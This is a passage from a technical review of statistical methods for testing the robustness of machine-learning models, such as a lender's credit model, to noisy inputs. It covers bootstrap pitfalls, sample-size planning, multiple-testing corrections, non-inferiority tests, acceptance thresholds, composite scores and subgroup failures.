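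The paper reports that all three methods beat the baseline on the unperturbed articles, with p-values below 0.001. One method replaced the names of diseases, drugs and similar terms with general markers in half of the training articles. But its F1 score, pooled over all labels, was 0.668, the same as the baseline's, and the 95% intervals were nearly identical (0.665 to 0.671 and 0.665 to 0.670).

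Their methods section describes paired one-sided t-tests over 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the test set, which could explain such a small p-value. The standard deviation of the difference across resamples is already the difference's standard error. A t-test that treats the resamples as 1,000 observations divides that standard error by the square root of 1,000, making it about 32 times too small.

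Suppose the difference in F1 is 0.0004, too small to show after rounding, and its true standard error is 0.001. The difference is 0.4 standard errors, so the correct p-value is 0.34. The t-test would instead give 12.6 standard errors and a p-value of practically zero. With 10,000 resamples it would give 40 standard errors, even though the number of labelled articles is the same.

The phrase "bootstrap significance testing" in the results section could also describe a sound test, but such a test would need a difference of about three standard errors to reach a p-value of 0.001. The two F1 scores differ by less than 0.001, so the standard error of their difference would have to be below about 0.0003. This is hard to believe when the models' precision and recall each differ by about 0.02 and each F1 score has a standard error of about 0.0014.

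The study's main finding about robustness doesn't depend on these tests. In the harshest perturbation, Ming and colleagues replaced every medical term they identified in the chosen categories with a different one of the same kind, and also randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words. The baseline's F1 score fell from 0.668 to 0.573, while the model that combined two of the training methods fell from 0.671 to 0.604. The 95% intervals for the perturbed scores, 0.569 to 0.576 and 0.601 to 0.607, are far apart.

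### Fixed and fresh noise in the bootstrap

As already mentioned, RGR varied more when Sokolov and colleagues drew fresh noise for each bootstrap redraw than when they kept one fixed draw. In their 2,000 redraws of 300 German loan applicants, fresh noise also lowered RGR's correlations with their measures of accuracy and explainability:

| Model | Correlation of RGR with | Fixed noise | Fresh noise |
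|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Accuracy | 0.160 | 0.127 |
| Logistic regression | Explainability | 0.597 | 0.430 |
| Random forest | Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| Random forest | Explainability | 0.342 | 0.329 |

Fresh noise affects RGR but not the other two measures, so it adds variation that they don't share. The effect on a combined score was small. When Sokolov and colleagues multiplied the scores of the two models together, the correlation between those scores was 0.722 with fixed noise and 0.712 with fresh noise.

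Fresh noise sounds more thorough, but their version of it can exaggerate the uncertainty. They drew new noise for each of the 300 applicants and then redrew applicants from that altered sample. For a simple average with separate noise for each applicant, this counts the noise twice. Each redraw has new noise, and the redrawing of applicants also picks up differences that the noise created between them. The bootstrap variance becomes

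(between-case variance + 2 × within-case variance / K) / n

In the invented example, the standard error with one copy would be 0.0102 instead of the correct 0.0079. With 20 copies it would be 0.0049 instead of 0.0047, so the double counting has little effect once K is large. RGR is not a simple average, but double counting probably affects it in a similar way.

With fixed noise, each resampled applicant keeps their own noise, so the bootstrap gives the correct 0.0079. Fixed noise is therefore reasonable when each applicant has separate noise. It fails when the applicants share a noise draw, because every bootstrap sample then contains the same error. In that case the analyst needs many shared draws and has to resample both the draws and the applicants.

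Sokolov and colleagues also used simulated data, where the true values were known, to check how often their 95% intervals contained the true value. They used nine scenarios with 100 to 800 test cases and repeated each 1,000 times. When they calculated all three measures on the same redrawn cases, the interval for the combined score contained the true value in 94.1% to 97.1% of repetitions. When they redrew the cases separately for each measure, the range was 80.2% to 99.8%. This is good evidence for keeping each applicant's results together when redrawing cases, but the simulation didn't compare fixed noise with fresh noise.

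### Choosing the numbers from a pilot run

To plan a test, the lender needs rough values for the two variances. It can get them from a small pilot run:

1. Take a few hundred cases and make 5 to 10 noisy copies of each.
2. For each case, calculate the variance of its drops over the copies, dividing by the number of copies minus 1. The average of these is the within-case variance.
3. Calculate the variance of the cases' average drops, and subtract the within-case variance divided by the number of copies. The result is the between-case variance. If it is negative, use zero.
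4. Choose the smallest drop that the test should detect, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a drop of that size.
5. Calculate the number of test cases needed for several values of K.

Step 3 needs the subtraction because the noise also makes the cases' averages differ. With five copies in the example, the variance of those averages would be about 0.0283, and subtracting 0.0417 / 5 gives the correct 0.0200. Wang tried the calculation on two language models with five answers to each mathematics problem. Without the correction, the estimate of the between-problem variance was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

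For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of test cases is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (between-case variance + within-case variance / K) / (smallest drop to detect)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution, for the 5% level and the 80% power. This adapts a formula of Miller's for comparing two language models. To detect a drop of 0.01 in the example, the lender would need these numbers of applicants, to the nearest ten:

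| Copies per applicant | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,810 |
| 5 | 1,750 |
| 20 | 1,370 |
| 100 | 1,260 |

Going from one copy to five reduces the number of applicants needed by more than half, while going from 20 to 100 reduces it by only 8%. Halving the smallest drop the test should detect would quadruple every figure.

Often the lender can't get data on more past applicants. It can then solve the formula for the smallest drop it could reliably detect, which is 2.49 times the standard error. With 1,000 applicants and 20 copies this is 0.012, and with 150 applicants it is 0.030. A lender that couldn't tolerate a loss of two percentage points would therefore learn little from a non-significant result on 150 applicants.

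If the lender can choose both numbers, the best K depends on costs. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

K = √( (within-case variance / between-case variance) × (cost of a case / cost of a prediction) )

If a labelled case costs 100 times as much as running the model once, the best K in the example is about 14. If cases cost nothing extra, each prediction is best used on a new applicant until there are none left, after which repeats make sense.

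Messing reached a similar result on the general-knowledge test, using a pilot run of 30 questions. The best plan was to add questions until none were left, then add new wordings. Asking each question three times with the same wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same number of model calls.

More repeats are worthwhile when most of the variation is within cases. Wang found this to be typical when comparing language models, which can give a different answer each time. With one answer per problem on a 164-problem programming test, a paired comparison could detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. Averaging over many answers per problem reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. If the model's original answers also vary, the formula needs another term for their variance, divided by the number of original answers per case.

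For the AUC, the lender calculates the variation separately for defaulters and repayers, using the fall in each applicant's contribution to the AUC under DeLong's method. If 100 of 1,000 applicants defaulted, the variation among those 100 will usually account for most of the uncertainty, so the lender should base the sample size on the number of defaulters.

The lender should use the pilot run to estimate variances, not to look for a significant drop. It then fixes n and K before the main test. If it keeps adding applicants until the p-value falls below 0.05, it will too often find a significant drop when the perturbation does no harm.

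### Testing many perturbations

A lender that tries four kinds of perturbation at five strengths runs 20 tests. If no perturbation reduces performance and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten perturbations on the chat questions alone. At the same threshold, those 260 tests would produce about 13 false positives on average if no perturbation did any harm.

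The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 cutoff by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction is never stricter, and it also keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. To apply it, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / m. If it is below that cutoff, the analyst compares the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff.

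| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One of these drops is significant under the Bonferroni correction, and two are significant under Holm's. Four are significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because it includes the largest p-value that falls below its own cutoff and every smaller one. This procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported drops, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

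Zang and colleagues used a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that divides each cutoff by the estimated probability that the perturbation is harmless. Perturbations of the responses get more lenient cutoffs if they seem to degrade predictions more often than perturbations of the prompts do. This method is reasonable for a survey of possible weaknesses, where a few false alarms matter little. Holm is safer if a single significant drop would lead the lender to reject a model.

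These corrections require enough reshuffles for a p-value to reach the cutoff. With 20 tests, Holm's first cutoff is 0.0025, so a sign-flip test needs at least 399 reshuffles.

Holm's correction also takes no account of how closely the tests are related. Results at 4% and 5% noise will usually be similar, so they hardly amount to two separate chances of a false alarm. The maximum-statistic permutation test allows for this:

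1. For each perturbation, divide the mean drop by its standard error to get a standardized drop.
2. Toss one coin per applicant. If it lands heads, reverse the signs of that applicant's drops under every perturbation.
3. Recalculate all the standardized drops, and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. For each perturbation, count the recorded values that are at least as large as its real standardized drop. The adjusted p-value is (1 + count) / 10,001.

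With 20 unrelated tests, a standardized drop has to reach about 2.8 to be significant. If the 20 tests are nearly identical, the cutoff falls to almost 1.64, the cutoff for a single test. The method is approximate because all of an applicant's drops share the same original prediction, so reversing them together isn't quite the same as swapping labels, but this matters little with many applicants.

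Because noise strengths have a natural order, the lender can use a simpler method. Before testing, it decides to start with the strongest noise and work down, testing each strength at the full 5% level and stopping at the first one without a significant drop. If the test gives no false alarm at the first harmless strength, the lender stops there, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

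Suppose the p-values at 20%, 10%, 5% and 2% noise are 0.001, 0.008, 0.03 and 0.12. Testing in that order at the 5% level finds significant drops at the first three strengths, while Holm's method finds only two because its third cutoff is 0.025. But if the p-value at 20% had been 0.06, the lender would have had to stop there and ignore the other results. With four kinds of perturbation, the lender can test each kind's strengths in order at the 1.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%.

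The lender reverses the order if it wants to show that the drop is smaller than its margin. It then starts with the weakest noise and moves to stronger noise until a test fails to show this.

If the model has to pass such a test for every perturbation, the lender needs no correction for multiple tests. To pass them all, a model with an intolerable drop under one perturbation would have to pass that perturbation's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a good model becomes more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 12% chance of passing them all, so the lender needs a larger sample for each test than it would for a single test.

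## Deciding whether to accept the model

The lender with 1,000 past applicants found a drop in accuracy of 0.018, with a p-value of 0.015. The drop is probably real, but the lender still has to decide whether to use the model. Analysts mostly use one of three acceptance criteria:

- accept the model if the drop is not statistically significant
- accept it if the mean robustness score is above a threshold
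- accept it if a confidence bound, which allows for sampling error, clears the threshold or margin.

The same test results can pass one of these and fail another.

### No significant drop

Kübler and colleagues use the first criterion for compressed language models. Compression is supposed to leave a model as accurate as before, so any real loss deserves attention. With enough questions, their test can detect a loss of only 0.3 percentage points. They are also skeptical of fixed tolerances. Earlier researchers treated differences of up to two percentage points as negligible, a range Kübler and colleagues call arbitrary.

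The criterion works less well for noisy inputs. Wrong incomes nearly always reduce accuracy at least slightly, so almost any model will fail a large enough test and pass a small enough one. A lender can therefore make its model more likely to pass by testing fewer applicants. Suppose the true drop in accuracy is 0.018 and the noise changes the result for 6.2% of applicants. The model then passes about 92% of the time with 100 applicants, about 30% of the time with 1,000 and less than 1% of the time with 10,000.

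The criterion has an implicit margin equal to the smallest drop the test can reliably detect, which in this example is about 0.062 with 100 applicants and 0.020 with 1,000. An explicitly chosen margin may be somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't become more lenient when the lender collects less data.

Zang and colleagues require a minimum effect size, which stops tests with large samples from rejecting a model over a trivial drop in performance, but a test with a small sample can still pass a poor model.

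The criterion is more useful for changes that should make no difference, such as extra spaces in a text. A significant drop in performance then points to a fault in the model or the software.

### A mean score above a threshold

The second criterion is the easiest to apply. CognitiveScale, a software company, suggests in the documentation for its testing tool that compliance officers might approve models whose robustness score meets a threshold. The score function in TrustworthyMLR suits this use because, by default, it averages over ten noisy copies and returns a single number with no interval.

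A single score doesn't show how much the result might vary with other applicants. Suppose the threshold is 80% correct on perturbed inputs. A model that would get 78% right in the long run has about a 36% chance of reaching 80% on one noisy copy of 100 applicants, and about a 7% chance with 1,000. A model that would get 82% right in the long run fails about a quarter of the time with 100 applicants. Averaging over more noisy copies makes these mistakes rarer but can't eliminate them.

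The criterion is reasonable when the sample is so large that the uncertainty hardly matters. For example, with 200,000 applicants, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 0.001. The criterion is also good enough for choosing which of several early models to develop further, because a wrong choice at that stage does little harm.

### The non-inferiority test

The third criterion reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the drop is at least as large as the margin. The lender accepts the model only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Testing accuracy on one perturbed copy takes five steps.

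1. Before scoring any perturbed inputs, choose the margin and the error rate. Here the margin is 0.05 and the error rate is 5%, so a model with an intolerable drop would pass at most about 5% of the time.
2. Calculate the drop, which is the number of predictions that changed from right to wrong, minus the number that changed from wrong to right, divided by n.
3. Calculate the standard error of the drop, √((share of results that changed − drop²) / n).
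4. Calculate the upper bound, which is the drop + 1.645 × the standard error.
5. Accept the model if the upper bound is below the margin.

If each applicant has several perturbed copies, the analyst uses the applicant's average drop, as in the sign-flip test. For the AUC, the analyst can estimate the standard error with DeLong's method or the bootstrap.

The table compares the original example with a smaller test that has nearly the same drop.

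| | 1,000 applicants | 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from right to wrong | 40 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 22 | 2 |
| Drop in accuracy | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| p-value for "no drop" | 0.015 | 0.34 |
| Standard error | 0.0079 | 0.0244 |
| Upper bound on the drop | 0.031 | 0.060 |
| p-value for "a drop of at least 0.05" | 0.00002 | 0.11 |

Under the first criterion, the model fails with 1,000 applicants and passes with 100. The non-inferiority test gives the opposite result. With 1,000 applicants, the drop is real but almost certainly smaller than 0.05, so the model passes. With 100 applicants, the data are compatible with both no drop and a drop of 0.06, so the model does not pass.

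A good model is now more likely to pass when the test is larger. If the true drop is 0.018, the model has about a 40% chance of passing with 100 applicants and a 99% chance with 1,000.

Some researchers set a stricter error rate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares the accuracy of decision models, allows 2.5% instead of 5%. This is the same as requiring the upper end of an ordinary 95% interval to lie below the margin. The stricter rate replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises the bound for the 1,000 applicants to 0.033.

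The formula is unreliable when very few predictions change. If noise changed none of 50 predictions, the standard error would be zero and the model would pass at any margin. But if noise made 5.8% of all predictions wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no such case about 5% of the time. The lender therefore can't use these 50 applicants to rule out a drop of 0.05, and should use an exact method when so few predictions change.

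When a higher score is better, the analyst subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the score and checks that the result is above the threshold. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives formulas for both kinds of test that cover accuracy, the F1 score and similar measures, and allow for several records from the same person. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests the same kind of null hypothesis to check whether a classifier is less accurate on a user's data than on its original test data.

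### Pass, fail or undecided

The model passes if the upper bound on the drop is below the margin. If it doesn't pass, the lender also needs a lower bound on the drop. The model fails if the lower bound is above the margin. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

For the 1,000 applicants, the two bounds are 0.005 and 0.031. The model passes with a margin of 0.05 and would fail with a margin of 0.004. With a margin of 0.02 the result would be undecided, even though the observed drop of 0.018 is smaller than the margin.

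Sokolov and colleagues apply the same rule to a compliance score of 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. With a threshold of 0.75, the result is a pass because the whole interval is above it. With a threshold of 0.80, the result is undecided because the interval contains 0.80, although the score is higher. They would refer that case for further review instead of allowing or refusing the action. The result would be a fail only if the threshold were above 0.847.

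The 0.808 is the product of two scores (0.937 and 0.862) from a simulation in which one check authorizes an AI agent's action and a second check verifies the action afterward. Each check's score combines accuracy, explainability and robustness, so 0.808 is not a mean robustness score. If the researchers had assumed that errors in the two scores were unrelated, the interval would have run from 0.773 to 0.843. With a threshold of 0.77, the result would then have been a pass instead of undecided.

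Undecided results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed language model and its original. Singh checked whether each comparison showed that the two accuracies were within two percentage points, and whether they differed significantly.

| | Older models compressed by volunteers | Newer models compressed by one company |
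|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Shown to be within two points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because 11 comparisons met both conditions, like the lender's model, whose drop was significant but tolerable. Most comparisons in the bottom row would have counted as successes under a rule of "no significant drop".

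The usual remedy for an undecided result is to test more cases. To find how many are needed for an 80% chance of passing, the lender can use the earlier sample-size formula, replacing the smallest drop to detect with the margin minus the true drop.

If 6.2% of results change and the margin is 0.05, the lender needs about 420 applicants when the true drop is 0.02, but about 3,700 when it is 0.04. If the drop equals the margin, no sample is large enough.

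A smaller margin also requires more questions. For MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Singh calculates that 2,164 questions are typically enough for a margin of two points, but a margin of one point takes 8,656. If there is no true difference, these figures give 80% power for a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the model is worse by more than the margin. Singh presents them as giving 80% power to show that the model is neither worse nor better by more than the margin, but the power for that two-sided claim is only about 60%, because the test can fail in either direction.

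Singh advises anyone who can't get enough test cases to choose a wider margin and report it, or to report the difference and its interval without claiming that the model passed. The lender should choose any wider margin before seeing the results. It should also plan for a second attempt in advance, because testing again after an undecided result increases the chance that a bad model passes. Allowing an error rate of 2.5% at each of two attempts keeps the total at or below 5%.

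### Where thresholds come from

The best basis for a margin is the cost of errors. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year and a wrong decision costs it 500 on average. Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth 50,000 a year. If checking every applicant's payslip would remove the income errors and cost 150,000 a year, the checks would save money only if those errors lowered accuracy by more than three points. The margin is therefore 0.03. The model tested on 1,000 applicants has an upper bound of 0.031, so it would narrowly fail.

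Lending to someone who defaults usually costs more than refusing someone who would have repaid, and an average cost per error hides this difference. The lender can instead assign each decision its actual cost and test the rise in average cost per applicant. The margin would then be 15 per applicant (150,000 / 10,000).

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, likewise recommends a margin based on, for example, a service agreement or an energy budget over a round number. Hong and colleagues say the margin should come from knowledge of the field, so that smaller differences have no practical importance.

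A margin can also be based on the measured performance of alternative models. If the lender's old model has an AUC of 0.74 and the new one has 0.78, a margin of 0.02 means that the new model must keep at least half of its advantage. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses a similar rule for image-generating models. It sets the margin to the larger of half a comparison method's improvement and twice the standard error of the original model's score. The standard-error term prevents an unrealistically narrow margin when the improvement is small, but it also widens the margin when the test is smaller, which restores some of the incentive to test too few cases.

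The lender should also check how the old model performs on the same noisy applicant data. If the old model's performance would drop by 0.03, a drop of 0.025 in the new model is a poor reason to keep the old one.

Researchers often justify a margin by what they can measure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of two percentage points and states that it reflects the resolution of the measurement, "not by a cost". With 2,000 items and an accuracy near 95%, a 95% interval extends about one point either way. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) set a margin of 0.005 in AUC before its analysis and gave three reasons:

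- any meaningful difference would be larger
- the margin was about a tenth of the effect that the study was mainly about
- it was about as large as the variation between repeated training runs.

Only the first reason concerns whether a loss would matter to patients. The other two show that 0.005 is small compared with other numbers in the study.

Other margins are based on convention. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites large clinical trials as context for its margin. One trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia allowed a difference of eight percentage points, and a trial of HIV treatments allowed twelve. These trials are good precedents for the method, but their margins don't transfer, because the loss that is tolerable in exchange for giving children less amoxicillin has no bearing on how much loss a lender should tolerate.

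Many developers state no margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as its original, and none gave a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that the developers had measured afterward.

The work on SAFE AI from the group around Giudici contains several thresholds, with little justification for their values:

| Source | Result | Threshold | Reason given |
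|---|---|---|---|
| Giudici, sample report written by AI agents | Accuracy score of 0.6875 | 0.6 | None |
| The same report | RGR of 0.91, called strong | None | None |
| Sokolov and colleagues | Compliance score of 0.808 | 0.75 and 0.80 | Illustrative; a real threshold would reflect risk appetite |
| *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* | No test result reported | 1.96 for a test statistic | 5% false alarm rate |

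An organization's risk appetite is the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Basing the threshold on risk appetite leaves the choice to the operator, which is sensible because the operator bears at least part of the loss. But a bank that sets its threshold at 0.75 because of its risk appetite still has to explain why it didn't choose 0.70 or 0.80.

*Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* proposes a threshold of 1.96 as part of a plan to calculate thresholds with statistical tests. The plan is meant to follow ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk, which calls for organizations to compare risks with acceptance criteria. But a test statistic above 1.96 means only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Using 1.96 to accept a model amounts to requiring "no significant drop", which a model is more likely to pass when the test is small.

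A threshold is also meaningful for only one score, as the salary model's two verdicts showed, and only one kind of perturbation. When Sokolov and colleagues replaced the tail swap with normal noise in the simulation of an AI agent, every compliance score rose by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of its interval, easily enough to turn a fail into a pass.

### A floor on unperturbed performance

If a robustness threshold were the only criterion, a model that predicts the same risk for every applicant would pass. Its predictions never change when the inputs are perturbed, but it can't distinguish high-risk applicants from low-risk ones.

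Giudici's comparison of five models for predicting bitcoin prices has a less extreme example. A multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, was the most robust model, scoring 0.966 for robustness but only 0.452 for accuracy. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network designed for sequences, scored 0.924 for robustness and 0.887 for accuracy, and its typical prediction error was less than half the perceptron's. Random predictions score 0.5 on the rank-based accuracy measure that Giudici defines in the same slides. If the accuracy scores use that measure, the perceptron ranked prices worse than chance would.

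The lender therefore needs a separate minimum for performance on the original inputs. For example, it might accept a model only if the lower bound on its AUC on those inputs is above 0.75 and the upper bound on the drop in AUC under perturbation is below 0.02. If the lender uses accuracy instead, the minimum should be higher than the share of applicants who repay.

A single minimum for performance on the perturbed inputs would also reject useless models. It may be enough if the lender only cares how well the model predicts when incomes are wrong, but it doesn't show why a model failed. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.72 might improve with better income records, while one that falls from 0.73 to 0.72 needs to predict better even when incomes are correct.

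### Combining robustness with accuracy and explainability

Some organizations prefer a single overall score. The compliance score in the SAFE AI work combines accuracy, robustness and explainability. Explainability here means how much the predictions change when the analyst removes inputs. The analyst calculates each measure at a series of increasingly severe settings, such as stronger perturbations for robustness. The analyst then takes every combination of one accuracy, one explainability and one robustness value, averages the three values in each combination, and averages the results. With 21 settings per measure, there are 9,261 combinations.

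A combined score helps a committee rank many models, and it lets a strength in one area offset a small weakness in another. But the result depends heavily on the type of average. Sokolov and colleagues calculated the score in four ways for two models on the German loan records. The verdicts in the table are based on comparing the scores' 95% intervals with an invented threshold of 0.6.

| Type of average | Logistic regression | Verdict | Random forest | Verdict |
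|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.631 (0.603 to 0.661) | Pass | 0.672 (0.646 to 0.700) | Pass |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492 to 0.567) | Fail | 0.601 (0.567 to 0.632) | Undecided |
| Root mean square | 0.699 (0.678 to 0.725) | Pass | 0.721 (0.701 to 0.746) | Pass |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357 to 0.406) | Fail | 0.415 (0.394 to 0.438) | Fail |

The geometric mean multiplies the three values and takes the cube root, which penalizes a low value more than the ordinary mean does. The root mean square gives more weight to high values. TOPSIS compares a model's distance from the ideal result with its distance from the worst one. The random forest did better than the logistic regression under all four methods, so the choice of method matters less for ranking these two models than for comparing either with a fixed threshold.

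Averaging can also reverse a ranking. The next table shows the three scores Giudici reports for each bitcoin model, along with two simple averages of them.

| Model | Robustness | Accuracy | Explainability | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.966 | 0.452 | 0.511 | 0.643 | 0.607 |
| Radial basis function network | 0.954 | 0.452 | 0.544 | 0.650 | 0.617 |
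| Autoregressive neural network | 0.716 | 0.372 | 0.241 | 0.443 | 0.400 |
| Long short-term memory network | 0.961 | 0.819 | 0.112 | 0.631 | 0.445 |
| GRU | 0.924 | 0.887 | 0.178 | 0.663 | 0.526 |

The long short-term memory network is far more accurate than the radial basis function network and slightly more robust, but the ordinary mean of its scores is lower because it scores poorly on explainability. With a threshold of 0.64, the long short-term memory network would fail and the two inaccurate networks at the top of the table would pass. The geometric mean, which is meant to prevent a high score from hiding a low one, makes this worse by ranking both accurate models below the two inaccurate ones.

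Someone who sees only the combined score can't tell which of the three measures made it high or low. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a study of more than 500 models that combined five measures of reliability, including accuracy on familiar data and resistance to adversarial changes. The five mostly improved independently of one another, so a developer could raise the combined score without making the model more robust.

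Setting separate thresholds for accuracy, robustness and explainability avoids this, but it requires justifying three thresholds instead of one. Taking the lowest of the three scores has a similar effect but applies the same threshold to all three. The uncertainty in the lowest score is also hard to estimate when two scores are nearly equal. Sokolov and colleagues found that in this situation one standard method gave an interval 27% narrower than another for the logistic regression, with no guarantee that either was right.

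The compliance score also leaves out fairness, the remaining part of the SAFE framework. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes fairness as less formalized than the other three measures and proposes a way to check whether prediction errors are concentrated in particular groups. Without such a check, a lending model could get a high compliance score even if most of its errors affected one group of applicants.

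## Failures that an average over random perturbations misses

Suppose a lender tests its model on 1,000 past applicants, 100 of whom are self-employed. On the original inputs, the model is correct for 90% of the self-employed applicants and 90% of the others. When noise is added to the inputs, it is correct for only 70% of the self-employed, while its predictions for the other 900 don't change. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

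If 24 predictions for the self-employed change from right to wrong and 4 change from wrong to right, the upper bound on the overall drop in accuracy is 0.029, so this model passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05. For the self-employed alone, the drop is 0.20 with a lower bound of 0.12, so the model clearly fails for them.

The overall result would also change if the lender attracted more self-employed applicants. If their share rose from 10% to 30%, the same errors would lower accuracy by six points instead of two, which is more than the margin allows.

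### Scores by group

The simplest remedy is to calculate the drop separately for each group, but this takes many more applicants. The lender in an earlier example needed about 420 applicants for an 80% chance of passing, so if it tests ten groups, it needs about 420 in each. A group that makes up 2% of applicants reaches that number only in a sample of about 21,000, unless the lender deliberately collects more of its members.

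The lender also has to choose the right groups. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* cites a study of American mortgage applications in which race seemed to influence predictions little overall but strongly for large loans. Scoring by race and by loan size separately could miss a problem that affects one race only when the loan is large.

The same paper simulates 5,000 loan applicants, about 10% of them in a minority group, and adds noise only to the minority's predictions. The noise is severe, with one standard deviation moving a predicted probability of 0.50 to 0.90 or 0.10. Because the groups differ so much in size, the raw fairness scores could rank a fair model below an unfair one. A permutation test that accounts for group size distinguished the two models. It shuffles the group labels among applicants and recalculates the difference between the groups' errors. A lender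 could use the same test to check whether noise reduces accuracy more for one group than another.

### The worst-affected applicants

If the lender doesn't know which groups to check, it can make many noisy copies of each applicant's data, rank applicants by their average drop across those copies, and report the average drop for the worst 5%. In each case in the table, the model is right about every applicant before noise is added, and the noise makes 2% of all predictions wrong.

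| Who is affected | Overall drop | Drop among the worst 5% | Drop among the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on 2% of copies | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| One applicant in 10, on 20% of copies | 2 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| One applicant in 50, on every copy | 2 points | 40 points | 100 points |

These figures assume many copies per applicant. With only a few, some applicants look badly affected just by chance. In the first row, 20 copies per applicant would give a drop of about 11 points among the apparent worst 5%, although everyone's true drop is 2. To avoid this, the lender can pick the worst applicants using half of the copies and measure their drop on the other half. The result still depends on only 50 people if there are 1,000 applicants.

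### Finding unstable regions

Prakash and colleagues go further and look for what the worst-affected cases have in common. They use each case's prediction volatility, the typical size of the change in its prediction, and proceed as follows:

1. Take the 5% or 10% of cases with the highest volatility.
2. For each input, compare its distribution among these cases with its distribution among the rest.
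3. Alternatively, fit a small decision tree that predicts volatility from the inputs. Its branches describe the regions where volatility is high.
4. Perturb the suspicious inputs one at a time and plot each case's volatility against the value of the input.
5. Compare this plot with one that shows how the model's average prediction depends on the same input.

The comparison in step 2 uses the population stability index, which adds up the following amount over all the categories or ranges of an input:

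(share among worst cases − share among the rest) × ln(share among worst cases / share among the rest)

In the Taiwanese credit records, for example, one payment-status code covered 88% of the boosted trees' most volatile cases and 51% of the others. This code adds 0.37 × ln(0.88 / 0.51), or about 0.20, to the index. The index for this input was infinite only because another code covered 0.02% of the other cases and none of the volatile ones. Without that code, the index would be 0.85. Merging rare categories before computing the index avoids this problem.

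At 2% noise, the index for the boosted trees was 1.51 for the latest bill and 0.03 for age, so Prakash and colleagues examined the bill more closely. The trees' predictions went up and down repeatedly as the bill increased. The neural network learned a similar overall relation with few or no such reversals, which suggests the trees' reversals were mostly unnecessary. The researchers suggest forcing the trees' predictions to move in only one direction as an input rises, where that makes sense.

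Reversals also help separate instability from justified sensitivity, because a justified change, even a sharp one, should keep moving the predictions in the same direction. For one of the earlier payments, the researchers found both a sharp change and many reversals, and attributed the volatility to a mixture of the two.

A high index doesn't always mean the model has a fault. The linear model's index for the latest bill was 2.01, higher than that of the trees, even though a linear model responds to a given change in the bill in the same way at every level, at least on the log-odds scale. Its high index may come from the perturbation method, for example from clipping, which reduces the noise more for some customers than for others. High volatility can also be harmless, because a large change in a very low risk may leave the lender's decision unchanged. A lender that cares about decisions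 can fit the tree in step 3 to each applicant's drop in accuracy instead. Either way, the lender should confirm any region it finds on new applicants, since searching many regions is likely to turn up some that look bad by chance.

### Allowing for difficulty

Some applicants are hard to classify with or without noise. Losing a few of these may be unavoidable, whereas a model that fails on easy cases is more worrying. Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, in *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, measure difficulty with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form,

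probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance of being right about a case with difficulty −1 and a 50% chance for a case with difficulty 1. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models were right about which cases.

The researchers tested 18 kinds of model on three public datasets, adding noise of 20% of each input's standard deviation. They sorted the cases into bins by difficulty and measured how well the predictions before and after the noise agreed. Agreement was usually lowest for the hardest cases, but not always. On images of handwritten digits, a model made of if-then rules predicted "6" for 479 images in the easiest bin before the noise and for only 256 after it.

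Their measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, exaggerates some of these failures. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when nearly all the cases in a bin get the same prediction. If a model predicts "6" for 100 images and noise changes five of the predictions, kappa is 0, even though 95% of the predictions stay the same. The fall from 479 to 256 is serious whichever measure is used, but a low kappa in an easy bin may not be.

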